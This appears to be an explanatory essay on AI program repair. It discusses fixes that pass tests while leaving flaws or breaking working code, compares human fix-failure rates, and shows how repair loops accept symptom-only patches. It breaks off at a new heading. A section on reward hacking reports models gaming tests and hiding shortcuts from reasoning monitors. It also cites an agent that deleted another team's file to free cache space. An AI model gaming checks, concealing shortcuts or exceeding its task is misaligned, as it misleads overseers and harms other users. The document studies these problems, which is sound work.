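# Do AI models introduce new flaws when they fix the ones pointed out to them?

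## Two ways a fix can fail

Automated program repair, in which software corrects faults in other software, is older than large language models, but they have changed its scale. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 2,294 reported problems from real Python projects, and the best model solved 1.96% of them. By early 2026 the top score on a screened subset of 500 had reached 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Models revise prose in much the same way, rewriting a paragraph after a reviewer objects to it.

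A score of this kind counts repairs that pass a set of tests, but a repair can pass them without making the program better. It can leave the fault in place in a form that nobody has reported yet, or it can break something that worked. Human programmers make both mistakes, so the ideas for studying the problem predate AI models.

### Complaints, patches and loops

A *complaint* is the report that starts a repair, such as a failing test, a crash report, a review comment or a critic's remark. A *patch* is a change meant to remove the reported flaw. A *repair loop* alternates complaints and patches until it meets a stopping rule, such as the tests passing, the budget running out, or no complaints remaining. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) study a loop that stops when no complaints remain. The model searches a program for bugs, patches what it finds,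 and repeats this on the patched program until it finds none. The model writes its own complaints in this loop, whereas a test suite or a person supplies them in others.

A complaint usually describes a *symptom*, which is what visibly went wrong. The *cause* is the mistake behind it, which may be many lines earlier or in another file. For example, a bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, caused a crash when users created a point such as (1, 2) with automatic evaluation of expressions switched off. The error message was "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although neither coordinate was imaginary. The message came from a check on the imaginary part of each coordinate. With evaluation off, that imaginary part came back in a form that Python treats as true whatever the coordinate is, so the check always raised the error.

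SymPy's developers corrected how the check reads the imaginary part. CodeStory, an AI coding tool, wrote a patch that skips the check whenever evaluation is off. Both changes stop the reported crash and pass the benchmark's tests. But Wang, Pradel and Liu showed in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) that CodeStory's patch lets a user create a point with an imaginary coordinate, which the check was meant to prevent. In work on security flaws, *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) uses the term "crash-site suppression" for patches that suppress a failure at the point where it appears.

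### Coverage and disruption

The two criteria come from *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?* (Gu, Barr and colleagues, 2010). The researchers had noticed that programmers tend to test a fix by rerunning only the input that failed, and accept it if no error appears. Bad fixes and their duplicate reports made up 9% of the Apache projects' bug database. To describe what rerunning one input misses, the researchers treat a program as a function from inputs to outputs.

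Let $I$ be the set of all inputs the program accepts, and let $\varphi$ be the condition that the flaw violates, for instance "the program does not crash". Write $P_{\text{old}}$ for the program before the fix $f$, $P_f$ for the program after it, and $P^{*}$ for an ideal version that is always right. Three sets then matter, with the letters simplified here:

$$T = \{\, i \in I : P_{\text{old}}(i) \text{ violates } \varphi \,\}$$

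$$C_f = \{\, i \in T : P_f(i) \text{ satisfies } \varphi \,\}$$

$$B_f = \{\, i \in I \setminus T : P_f(i) \neq P^{*}(i) \,\}$$

$T$ is the set of all inputs that trigger the flaw. The complaint typically quotes one of them. $C_f$ is the part of $T$ that the fix handles, and its size relative to $T$ is the fix's *coverage*. $B_f$, the fix's *disruption*, is the set of inputs outside $T$ on which the patched program gives a wrong result. An ideal fix has $C_f = T$ and an empty $B_f$. A fix is incomplete if $C_f$ is smaller than $T$, and bug-introducing if it adds inputs to $B_f$.

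Read literally, $B_f$ also includes inputs on which the old program was already wrong for an unrelated reason. Nobody has $P^{*}$ to compare with, so Gu and colleagues use substitutes. They run the project's test suite on the patched program, then feed random inputs from outside $T$ to the old and new versions and count each difference as a disruption. This comparison would also penalize a patch that happened to improve some unrelated output.

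In one of their cases, the fixes failed on each criterion in turn. Rhino, a JavaScript interpreter, lacked a fallback for calls to methods that do not exist. The programmer's first fix failed on coverage because it left out one kind of call, about which a comment in the code included the words "no idea what to do". The second version handled every triggering input but caused *regressions*, meaning it broke behaviour that had worked before. The third version had neither problem. The final patch was under 100 lines long and took three months to produce.

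The distinction also applies to prose, though more loosely. If a reviewer objects that a claim lacks support, a model might delete the sentence that makes it but leave the same claim two pages later, or it might delete a qualification that a later argument needs.

### Three patches for one crash

Consider an invented function that reports the average temperature at a weather station, in Celsius or Fahrenheit:

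```
def report(readings, unit):
    avg = average(readings)      # gives None if the list is empty
    if unit == "C":
        return str(round(avg)) + " °C"
    return str(round(avg * 9/5 + 32)) + " °F"
```

If the station sent no readings, `avg` is `None`, Python's marker for a missing value, and any arithmetic on it crashes. The right output in that case would be "no data". A user complains that `report([], "C")` crashes at the line that rounds the Celsius figure. That crash is a symptom of the function continuing when there is no average.

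Three programmers send in patches. The first patch uses 0 if `avg` is missing at the line that crashes. The second corrects the line where `avg` gets its value, so that the function returns "no data" when there is nothing to average. The third adds a rule at the top that returns "no data" for any list with fewer than three readings.

| Input | Before | Guard | Source correction | Length rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
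| Empty list, Celsius (the complaint) | crash | "0 °C" | "no data" | "no data" |
| Empty list, Fahrenheit | crash | crash | "no data" | "no data" |
| One or two readings | right | right | right | "no data" |
| Three or more readings | right | right | right | right |

Here $T$ has two members, the empty list in each unit. The guard covers one of them if $\varphi$ is "the program does not crash", but neither if $\varphi$ is "the program gives the right report", because the program now reports freezing point for a station that sent nothing. Coverage therefore depends on how one states the flaw, and a complaint that quotes only a crash makes the weaker statement more likely. The guard's disruption is zero under both statements.

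The length rule has full coverage on both statements of the flaw, but it causes disruption because every list of one or two readings used to produce a correct report and no longer does. The source correction has full coverage and no disruption. Fixing a flaw at its source can also cause disruption, though. If the programmer had changed the shared `average` function instead, any other part of the program that relied on receiving `None` might have broken.

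Gu and colleagues call one fix better than another if it covers at least everything the other covers and disrupts nothing that the other leaves alone. By this definition, the source correction is better than both the guard and the length rule. Neither of those two is better than the other, because one covers less and the other disrupts more. Choosing between them would require facts outside the definitions, such as how often stations send short lists and how much harm a false 0 °C does.

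### How benchmarks approximate the two criteria

For a real program nobody can write out $T$, let alone everything outside it, so benchmarks take samples. Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench from changes that developers had merged to resolve a reported issue. They ran each project's tests before and after the change and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. These *fail-to-pass* tests sample $T$ and check that the reported issue is fixed. *Pass-to-pass* tests, which pass both before and after the change, sample the rest of $I$ and check that old behaviour survives. The median task has 51 of them.

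The samples can be very small. Suppose the weather function had one fail-to-pass test, which checks that `report([], "C")` does not crash, and one pass-to-pass test, which uses five readings. All three patches would pass both. If the fail-to-pass test also required the text "no data", the patch with the guard would fail, but the one with the length rule would still pass.

Real fail-to-pass tests can stay just as close to the complaint. In another SymPy task, a function crashed on the formula (2\*x)/(x-1), and the new test checks only that formula. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives this as an example of a good task, and the developer who screened it gave the test the best mark. That mark is fair for a check on the complaint, but the test added only one member to $T$.

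SWE-bench also combines the two criteria into one result. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that a partial fix, a fix that causes a regression and a failure to produce any valid patch all count as the same unsuccessful attempt. The overall score therefore cannot show whether a model failed to fix the issue fully or broke something else. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, count the two failures separately. They record a "silent miss" when an AI agent submits work that fails the tests for the current request, and a regression when a test that used to pass now fails.

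Both of these benchmarks grade with *hidden tests*, which the fixer never sees. "Hidden" describes who can see a test, not what it checks, so a hidden test may be of either kind. Hiding matters because a fixer that can run a test while working can tailor its fix to pass it. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, argue that a test whose result has guided a revision still belongs in the record but no longer counts as unseen evidence. They cite an experiment on 449 tasks in which models' patches first had to pass visible tests written by another AI tool. Of the patches that passed, 50 of 229 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 from GPT-4o then failed the hidden tests. These are old models, and the rates may not carry over to current ones.

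### Why a full pass is not proof

A patch that passes every fail-to-pass, pass-to-pass and hidden test may still be unsound. Nafis (2026), in *Decided or Open?*, explains this with a point that goes back to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, that a test can show a patch is wrong but never that it is right. Researchers call a patch that passes all the available tests *plausible* and reserve "correct" for something stronger.

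SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they made their own fix. When Wang and colleagues ran the rest of each project's tests on passing patches from three AI tools, 7.8% of the patches failed. They then generated new tests to compare the patches with the developers' fixes, and found differences in 29.6% of the patches. They inspected 77 of these differing patches by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide on the other 51.

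A later benchmark has the same weakness. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited SWE-Bench Pro and found tasks whose hidden tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. A review by AI agents under human supervision flagged 4.1% of the tasks for this problem, and a panel of engineers flagged 9.4%.

Tests can also reject correct fixes, so a failed test is weaker evidence of a bad fix than it looks. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) describes a test that failed on the faulty program and passed on the developers' fix, as a fail-to-pass test should. Yet about a third of the incorrect patches in the sample passed it, and about half of the correct ones failed. OpenAI re-examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models often failed and found that 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description. One set of tests required a function with a particular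 name that the description never mentioned.

A model can also tailor its fix to a hidden test if it saw the answer in training. The same audit found that every leading model it probed could reproduce some of the developers' fixes or task descriptions from memory. On one task, GPT-5.2 remembered a parameter name from the release notes of the web framework Django. The tests required that name, but the task didn't specify it.

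### The question in two parts

To find out whether AI models introduce new flaws when they fix old ones, we need to count how often their patches leave some of $T$ uncovered and how often they disrupt what worked. We also need to know what causes these side effects. A repair loop gives the model a narrow target, made up of one symptom and a rule for when to stop. This narrowness may cause the side effects, or the same model might do the same damage if asked to make the whole program right.

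We can't settle this with counts alone. The guard in the weather example seems to come from a narrow target, since it does only what the complaint asked. The length rule doesn't seem to, because the crash could have been fixed without rejecting lists of two readings.

Researchers have offered three explanations, which could each be right about some cases. The first is that repair loops target the complaint, so the model satisfies whatever check is visible at the expense of what the user wanted. *SpecBench* (2026) and *Building to the Test* (2026) support this explanation. Cuadron and Gupta instead blame unchecked work, saying that agents make mistakes nobody points out, report the job as done, and build the next change on top. Wang-Lin and colleagues think the damage comes from revising work that was already sound, because a model looking for bugs will report them even in a program that has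 none. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) gives their view some support.

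## How often human developers' fixes fail or cause new bugs

A rate of bad fixes by AI models means little without a human rate to compare it with. The many published human rates range from about 0.5% to 45%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers counted and how they recognised a bad fix.

### Fixes that went wrong after release

In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and affected users. These percentages are shares of fixes, as a comparison with AI requires, but they don't separate fixes that left the bug in place from fixes that caused a new one.

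Concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of parts of a program that run at the same time, were the hardest to fix, and 39% of the fixes for them were incorrect. A programmer who adds a lock to keep two threads from changing the same data can easily leave each thread waiting for the other.

Developers who had never touched the files involved made 27% of the incorrect fixes. Yin and colleagues take this as a sign that developers often don't know enough about the code they are fixing. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison to the share of correct fixes these newcomers made. If they also made 27% of the correct fixes, they would be no more likely than other developers to get a fix wrong.

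A blog post on the study, *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), lists time pressure and narrow focus among the main causes. The developer works on the reported failure and often doesn't check whether other places need the same change. Testers then check only that the reported failure is gone. If that is right, narrow focus harms human fixes too, and the problem may not have started with AI repair loops.

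Gu and colleagues started from bug reports instead of fixes. Developers reopen a report when its fix fails regression testing or the symptom returns, so the researchers read the comments on reopened bugs in three Java projects. Some programmers admitted their mistakes there, with remarks such as "Oops, missed one code path." Between 4% and 7.25% of all bugs were reopened, and a bad fix was the reason for 66% to 80% of the reopenings. Multiplying the two rates for each project shows that bad fixes led developers to reopen 4.8% of all bugs in Ant, 3.6% in Rhino and 2.9% in AspectJ.

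The study's 9% for the whole Apache database comes from 1,977 bad fixes and 830 duplicate reports among 31,201 bugs. This is a share of bugs rather than fixes, and developers never fix many of the bugs in a database. *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?* (Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, 2005) reports that only 47% of Eclipse bugs and 27% of Mozilla bugs were marked "fixed". If Apache's database was similar, the share of fixes that were bad would be at least twice the share of bugs. Gu and colleagues also say that they undercount bad fixes, because people don't always reopen the report after one.

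*Repairing Deep Neural Networks* (2020) examined a random sample of 100 fixes for deep-learning code from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and found from the replies that 29% had caused a different bug. People who answer questions there usually can't run the asker's whole program, and no project reviews their code before someone uses it. In that respect, these fixes are more like a chatbot's suggestions than kernel patches.

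### Security fixes

Security flaws are better documented. Each publicly known flaw gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists it, often with links to the commits that fixed it. A *commit* is one recorded change in a project's version history.

Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, collected 4,080 fixing commits for 3,094 vulnerabilities. The NVD listed several commits in one project for 11.5% of the vulnerabilities. That share rose to 22% when the researchers also searched each project's history for commits that mentioned the same CVE number or the identifier of the known fix. They excluded vulnerabilities whose commits all fell within 24 hours, reasoning that developers had merely split one fix into pieces. They examined a random 50 of the remaining 440 vulnerabilities by hand.

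The original patch was incomplete in 26 of the 50 cases and introduced a new error in 17, with four cases counted in both. Scaling these counts up to the 440 and dividing by all 3,094 gives about 7% incomplete fixes, 5% harmful ones, and 11% with at least one of the two problems. With a sample of 50, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 5% to 9% for incomplete fixes and 3% to 7% for harmful ones. The true rates are probably higher, because the search finds a case only if a developer mentioned the earlier fix or the CVE number, and the newest patches had had little time for problems to show up.

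Developers took a median of 33 days to correct the harmful patches but about half a year to correct the incomplete ones. Users run into regressions, but a remaining security hole may go unnoticed until someone looks for it. Studies that rely on complaints therefore tend to miss incomplete fixes more often than regressions.

The largest count comes from Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*. They found 25,113 vulnerabilities with open-source patches in the NVD, of which 1,646 had more than one patch. Three security researchers sorted these 1,646 by hand. The commonest reason was harmless, since 830 needed separate patches for different branches or projects. An incomplete fix was a reason in 641 cases and a bug-introducing fix in 119. As shares of the whole, that is

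$$\frac{641}{25{,}113} \approx 2.6\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{119}{25{,}113} \approx 0.5\%.$$

Two of their Linux cases show how small the mistakes can be. In one, an attacker could give the XFS file system a count so large that it caused an overflow. The first patch rejected any count above a maximum, but it failed on coverage: the code stored the count as a signed integer, so some huge values came out negative and passed the check. Eighteen days later, a second patch made the variable unsigned.

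The other case was a disruption. Linux crashed if someone created a network device with illegal characters in its name, so a developer added a call to a function that checks names. The function returns zero or more on success, but the developer treated only zero as success. The patched kernel rejected most valid names.

### Why the database shares are so low

Qi and colleagues' shares are several times smaller than Yin and colleagues' range, mainly because they count a bad fix only if the NVD entry lists the follow-up patch. Li and Paxson point out that the database's analysts rarely revisit an entry after publishing it. Woo, Choi and Lee (2025), in *A large-scale analysis of the effectiveness of publicly reported security patches*, give an idea of how many bad fixes such a count misses. They automatically checked 8,100 security patches for later commits that supplemented them, and found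 that 476 (5.9%) had needed one. For 84.6% of the 476, the public reports didn't mention that the patch had needed a supplement. Counting only the disclosed cases would have given about 0.9%.

The way CVE numbers are assigned hides more failed fixes. In 2018 the developers of Electron, a tool for building desktop applications, tried to block malicious links with a blacklist, but it mishandled upper and lower case, so attackers could still get through. The second patch received its own CVE number, and a search for vulnerabilities with several patches can miss such pairs. Qi and colleagues found no case with a CVE number issued after 2020 in which the first patch created a new vulnerability. They connect this with rules that put more weight on assigning new numbers, so the drop may be due more to the change in numbering than to better patches.

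A security patch that breaks an ordinary feature may never appear in the database, because the breakage isn't a vulnerability. For all these reasons, 2.6% and 0.5% are lower bounds.

One difference instead makes the gap between the two studies look smaller than it is. Qi and colleagues give the time from first to last patch for 518 of the incomplete fixes, and 336 of them took less than a day. Li and Paxson would have treated most of those 336 as single fixes made in several pieces and not counted them as incomplete. Leaving them out would lower Qi and colleagues' share, which is already the smaller of the two.

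### What goes wrong in a Linux security fix

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, studied why fixes fail rather than how often. They searched 17 bug trackers and vulnerability databases for words such as "incomplete" and "incorrect", and found 26 failed fixes in the Linux kernel. They call all of these incomplete, including patches that added a new flaw. They also quote a figure of 12% for such fixes, which appears to be the sum of Li and Paxson's 7% and 5%.

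Some developers treated the symptom of a crash instead of its cause, a mistake AI models also make when they patch the crash site. In one case, the kernel crashed on a null pointer, and the first patch tried to handle the pointer. The patch that worked added a lock, which suggests that the cause was a race between threads. In another case, a developer removed a check that was stopping the kernel, which allowed the kernel to free the same memory twice.

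Other developers understood the cause of a flaw but overlooked similar modules. One patch corrected a permissions flaw in several file systems but missed tmpfs, which keeps files in memory. Liu and colleagues looked for unpatched code that resembled an already patched flaw, using a tool that compares the structure of code changes. Across 1,615 Linux vulnerabilities, they found two incomplete fixes that nobody had reported.

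The remaining cause was a new semantic error, in which the developer had the right idea but wrote code that did something else. A patch meant to clear two unused fields cleared the wrong one, and for 1,564 days the kernel leaked whatever the other field held. In another patch, the developer added a correct check where the program could skip it.

The 26 cases can't show how common each cause is because they come from a keyword search, which misses developers who correct a patch without writing "incomplete" or "incorrect". They do show that unfamiliarity with the code explains only part of the problem, and Qi and colleagues agree. In almost all of their cases where a first patch created a new vulnerability, the patch's author was a founder, core developer or other highly experienced contributor.

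### Tracing a bug to the change that caused it

All the studies so far relied on someone's comments, messages or records to find bad fixes. Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller proposed a way to do it from the version history alone, and their initials gave the method its name, SZZ. It works backwards from a fix:

1. Find a commit that fixed a reported bug, usually from a bug number in its message.
2. List the old lines that the fix changed or deleted.
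3. Look up which earlier commit last touched each of those lines.
4. Drop commits that came after the bug report, unless there is other evidence against them, such as an earlier attempt to fix the same bug.

The commits that remain are the suspected causes. In the researchers' example, a fix changes three lines of a Java file. Developers had last edited those lines in February, May and June. The bug was reported in April, so only the February edit, which contains a division by zero, could have caused it.

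If a suspected cause was itself a fix, SZZ counts it as a fix that led to another fix. On this measure, 23.7% of fixes in Eclipse later led to another fix, while 8.1% of other changes led to a fix. In Mozilla, the figures were 45.2% and 38.1%. Each changed file is counted separately, so a fix that touches five files counts five times. The Eclipse result may not mean that repairing code is riskier than extending it, because the gap is much smaller in Mozilla and fixes tend to be made in troublesome code, where the next fix is likely to touch the same lines whoever wrote the last one.

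Purushothaman and Perry make a similar assumption in *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, where they report the 40% for the software of a large telephone switch. They treated a change as faulty if a later bug fix altered the same lines. They recognised that the later fix might concern an older defect, but ruled this out after looking at some sample data. They read the 40% from a chart that covers only changes whose lines were altered again, so the share among all fixes is probably lower. They also estimate that a one-line change has less than a 4% chance of introducing an error, so the size of the fix matters a great deal.

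### How far SZZ can be trusted

Researchers can check the method on Linux. Since 2013, its developers have labelled fixes with the commit that caused the bug, and reviewers see the label along with the patch. In *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023) ran six versions of SZZ on 76,046 of these pairs of fixes and causes. Precision (the share of blamed commits that really were the cause) and recall (the share of true causes that the method found) were both between 0.40 and 0.60. Wrongly blaming commits raises the estimated rate of bad fixes, while missing true causes lowers it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

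The method can't find some causes. In 17.47% of cases there was no line to trace, for example because the fix only added new lines. Over 13% of the commits that caused a bug changed none of the files that the fix changed. In one of these, a developer changed a constant that several files shared, so each file needed a unit conversion. The developer forgot one file. The later fix changed that file, but its history doesn't contain the commit that caused the bug.

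SZZ also treats the two kinds of bad fix differently. In the network-device case, the second patch edited the line that the first patch had added, so SZZ would correctly trace the bug to the first patch. In the XFS case, the second patch edited the variable's declaration, which the first patch had not touched. SZZ would trace the bug to the change that introduced the declaration and miss the incomplete fix. For the same reason, SZZ misses a fix that overlooks a similar module.

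Twenty years of refinements to SZZ raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by only 5 to 10 percentage points, according to *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026). AI agents now do considerably better. In *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) gave the coding agent Claude Code a repository and a fix, and let it choose how to search. In about 80% of runs, it read through the list of past commits before opening any of them, whereas SZZ starts from the changed lines. It scored 0.771 on 79 Java cases, ahead of ten other methods. The score rose to 0.938 after the researchers corrected wrong and ambiguous labels in the test set. They found those labels by studying the agent's failures, which favours the agent, but even the lower score is clearly better than line tracing achieves.

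### Chains of fixes

A fix that causes a bug will usually need another fix, which may cause another bug. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, looked for such chains among 1,579 regression bugs. They identified the bugs' causes and fixes mainly from bug reports, and used SZZ to fill gaps when a fix changed only one file.

One chain of faulty fixes occurred in the driver for Intel graphics chips. A commit meant to handle faulty firmware caused a crash on some machines. The fix for the crash restricted memory access to a valid range, but used the wrong size for that range on an older chip. The correction for the older chip caused a third bug. The chain lasted 290 days, and the driver's main developer wrote of wanting to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix".

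Chains that long are rare. Of 1,542 fixing commits, 60 (3.9%) also introduced a regression. These 60 produced 100 chains, because chains can share commits, and one group of 14 linked bugs in power-management code accounts for 24 of them. Of the 100 chains, 95 contain two bugs and five contain three. The paper gives chain lengths of three to six because it counts the links between bugs and commits. In total, 133 bugs (8.4%) belonged to a chain.

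The 3.9% is also a low estimate, because it excludes incomplete fixes and any regression whose cause the researchers couldn't identify. In a comparison based on one Linux version, bugs in chains took on average 2.4 times as long to fix as isolated regressions. About 74% of the bugs in chains were faults in a specific function, such as a device driver, rather than in timing or memory use. Xiao and colleagues attribute that share to a lack of regression tests, because developers can hardly check a change on every kind of hardware it affects. Most human chains ended after one bad fix, but the developers had months of user reports to help them. An AI repair loop can go through several rounds in minutes, before any user has seen the result.

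### Which figure to set beside an AI figure

| Study | Percentage of what | Sign of a bad fix | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | sampled fixes for post-release bugs in operating systems | incorrect, with effects on users | 14.8–24.4% |
| Gu and colleagues | all bugs in three Java projects | reopened report, read by hand | 2.9–4.8% |
| *Repairing Deep Neural Networks* | 100 fixes posted on Stack Overflow | replies describing a new bug | 29% |
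| Li and Paxson | vulnerabilities with open-source fixes | later commit naming the CVE or the fix; 50 read by hand | 7% incomplete, 5% harmful |
| Woo and colleagues | security patches in the NVD | supplementary commit, found automatically | 5.9% |
| Qi and colleagues | vulnerabilities with patches in the NVD | several patches in the entry, read by hand | 2.6% incomplete, 0.5% bug-introducing |
| Xiao and colleagues | commits that fixed Linux regressions | link to a later regression | 3.9% |
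| Śliwerski and colleagues | single-file changes that were fixes | later fix to the same lines | 23.7% and 45.2% |
| Purushothaman and Perry | bug-fix changes in telephone software | later fix to the same lines | about 40% |

A percentage's denominator can get misstated when one paper cites another. Li and Paxson cite Gu and colleagues' 9% as a share of bug *fixes* in three projects, but it was a share of *bugs* across all of Apache. The detection method can matter as much as the denominator. Measured by line tracing, 41.5% of all changes in Mozilla led to a later fix. *RippleGUItester* (2026) reports that 12.2% of changes to Firefox, Mozilla's browser, introduced bugs, based on links that developers recorded. The two figures also cover different periods and units, but better programming probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

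Failure rates for human fixes can't be compared directly with AI benchmark scores. SWE-bench treats the developers' own fixes as correct, so the human score is 100% by definition. The human studies also looked at released fixes, which had already passed whatever review and testing their projects required and counted as bad only if someone later noticed a problem. A benchmark grades an AI patch as soon as the model submits it, using hidden tests written for the purpose.

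Yin and colleagues' range of 15% to 24% is the fairest comparison for AI patches that a project has reviewed, merged and released, provided that researchers follow those patches for as long and count the same kinds of failure. But the range comes from operating systems, where fixes are probably harder than in most software. For AI patches to security flaws, Li and Paxson's figures of 7% and 5% are more suitable because they separate failed fixes from new bugs, but only if researchers search for follow-up commits in the same way.

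A better comparison would take human and AI fixes from the same project and period, match them by size and type of bug, and trace later bugs with one method. Most of that method's errors would then affect both groups. SZZ would still be a poor choice, because it tends to miss fixes that repair one place but leave a similar one unrepaired. If AI models make that mistake more often than people do, the comparison would understate how often their fixes fail.

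## The view that repair loops aim at the complaint

An AI repair loop usually stops once the complaint it started with is gone. Such a loop keeps any change that ends the complaint, even one that doesn't correct the cause. In the weather example, both the guard and the source correction ended the complaint.

### Why nobody has to cheat

Suppose that each attempt by a model has a 0.2 chance of correcting the cause, a 0.3 chance of removing only the symptom, and a 0.5 chance of doing neither. The loop checks only whether the symptom has gone. It accepts the first patch that passes this check and tries again after a failure, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that the loop has closed the complaint after $n$ rounds is

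$$1 - 0.5^{\,n},$$

which is about 97% for five rounds. The share of closed complaints with a sound fix is

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.3} = 40\%.$$

The number of rounds doesn't appear in the second formula, because every round that closes a complaint does so with the same odds of a sound fix. For 100 complaints, the expected results are:

| | Cause corrected | Only symptom removed | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
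| One attempt | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Up to five rounds | 39 | 58 | 3 |
| No limit on rounds | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Up to five rounds, with a check that rejects symptom fixes | 67 | 0 | 33 |

Going from one attempt to five nearly doubles the number of sound fixes, so the loop is useful. But it also nearly doubles the number of flaws hidden behind closed complaints. The count of closed complaints, which rises from 50 to 97, does not separate sound fixes from flawed ones.

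In the last row, the same model faces a stricter check. It closes fewer complaints but corrects 28 more causes, because it can no longer stop at a symptom fix before finding the cause. The numbers are invented, but the argument holds as long as some unsound patches can pass the check.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, make the same argument about models that generate answers until one passes a set of unit tests. Resampling can't lower the chance that an accepted answer is wrong, so more computing power can't raise accuracy past a certain limit. On two collections of short programming problems, the best number of attempts was often below ten when the researchers penalized accepted wrong answers.

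Real complaints also differ in difficulty, which makes the result worse. Suppose the model has a 0.4 chance of correcting the cause in half of the complaints and no chance in the other half, with a 0.3 chance of a symptom fix in both. After the first round, the cause has been corrected in 40% of closed complaints, the same as before. After five rounds, that share falls to 31%, because the easier complaints close early and later rounds go mostly to the hard ones, where only a symptom fix can pass.

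Repair attempts aren't independent, because the model usually sees why the last patch failed. That could help it find the cause, or it could draw its attention to the line that crashed instead.

Adding AI reviewers works as a remedy only if they make different mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that adding judges can make a wrong answer more likely to pass when the judges share blind spots. If most of them would miss a certain error, a majority vote is more likely than a single judge to let it through. Stronger models make fewer errors, but the paper also found that their wrong outputs pass fixed checks more often.

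### When the model itself aims at the check

In the example above, the model's chances of producing each kind of fix never change, and the loop only filters its output. A model can also aim to pass the check. It may have learned to do this in training that rewarded passing tests, or work out during a task that adding a special case is the quickest way to pass. It then produces symptom fixes more often than it would if there were no check to pass.

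*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a measure without achieving the goal it is meant to track. Some researchers use the term for any gap between score and goal, including one that filtering alone could produce, so a high rate of reward hacking doesn't necessarily mean that a model tried to cheat.

There is evidence that training can teach the habit. *SpecBench* cites a benchmark by Thaman (2026) in which further reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes a passage from Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model that describes a related effect, though in training rather than repair. A small Google run put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Wording associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while the share of shortcuts that the model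 took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Current models differ widely in how often they game a task. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports tests by the safety company Gray Swan in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the task in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared cache, did so by deleting a 9,100 MB file that another team was using.

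If the rate can be as low as 0.8%, giving a model a target doesn't inevitably lead to gaming. Filtering is harder to eliminate because it also applies to honest mistakes. A model that never games a test will still write some patches that remove only the symptom, and the loop will accept them.

### Overfitting before language models

The best evidence that filtering is enough comes from older repair tools, which could not interpret what a test was for. GenProg, one of the best known, made random changes to a faulty program by deleting lines or copying in others from elsewhere in the program. It scored each variant by the tests it passed, kept and recombined the better ones, and stopped when a variant passed them all.

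Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, tested GenProg and a simpler tool, TrpAutoRepair, on faulty programs from an introductory C course. Their collection has 998 faulty versions of six small programs, such as one that finds the median of three numbers. Each program had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and the researchers generated most of the other automatically to exercise every branch of a correct solution. The tools used the instructor's tests to create patches, and the researchers ran the other set on every patch that passed.

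GenProg produced a passing patch in 25.9% of its attempts. With repeated attempts, it found at least one for 59.9% of the programs it tried to repair. But the median passing patch from either tool passed only 75% of the hidden tests. Machine-learning researchers call this *overfitting*, which means fitting known examples so closely that performance on new ones suffers. In programs that already passed most of their tests, the tools were about as likely to break a hidden test as to fix one.

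The patches did better on the hidden tests when the tools had more of the instructor's tests, as the selection argument predicts, because more tests leave fewer ways to pass without a sound fix. The kind of test also mattered. When the researchers swapped the two sets, patches guided by the generated tests did much worse on the instructor's tests.

The students who had written the programs also overfitted, and the tools did no worse. The students never saw the instructor's tests. After each submission they learned only how many had run and how many had passed, and they could submit as often as they liked until the deadline. Hiding the tests therefore doesn't prevent overfitting if the person or program making the repair can keep trying until all the tests pass.

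Le, Thung and colleagues (2018) also found overfitting in tools that analyse the program's logic and construct a patch to meet the conditions the tests impose, so GenProg's random edits aren't the whole explanation. *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) argues that the problem is built into repair without a full specification, because tests then only partly specify what is correct. That may be true in general, but Smith and colleagues' results show that the extent of overfitting depends on the tests.

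The subject is still relevant with language models. Ahmed and colleagues (2025) revisited it in *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* for models working on SWE-bench tasks. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) lists overfitted tests and patches that suppress symptoms among the lasting risks of AI repair.

### One model as writer and judge

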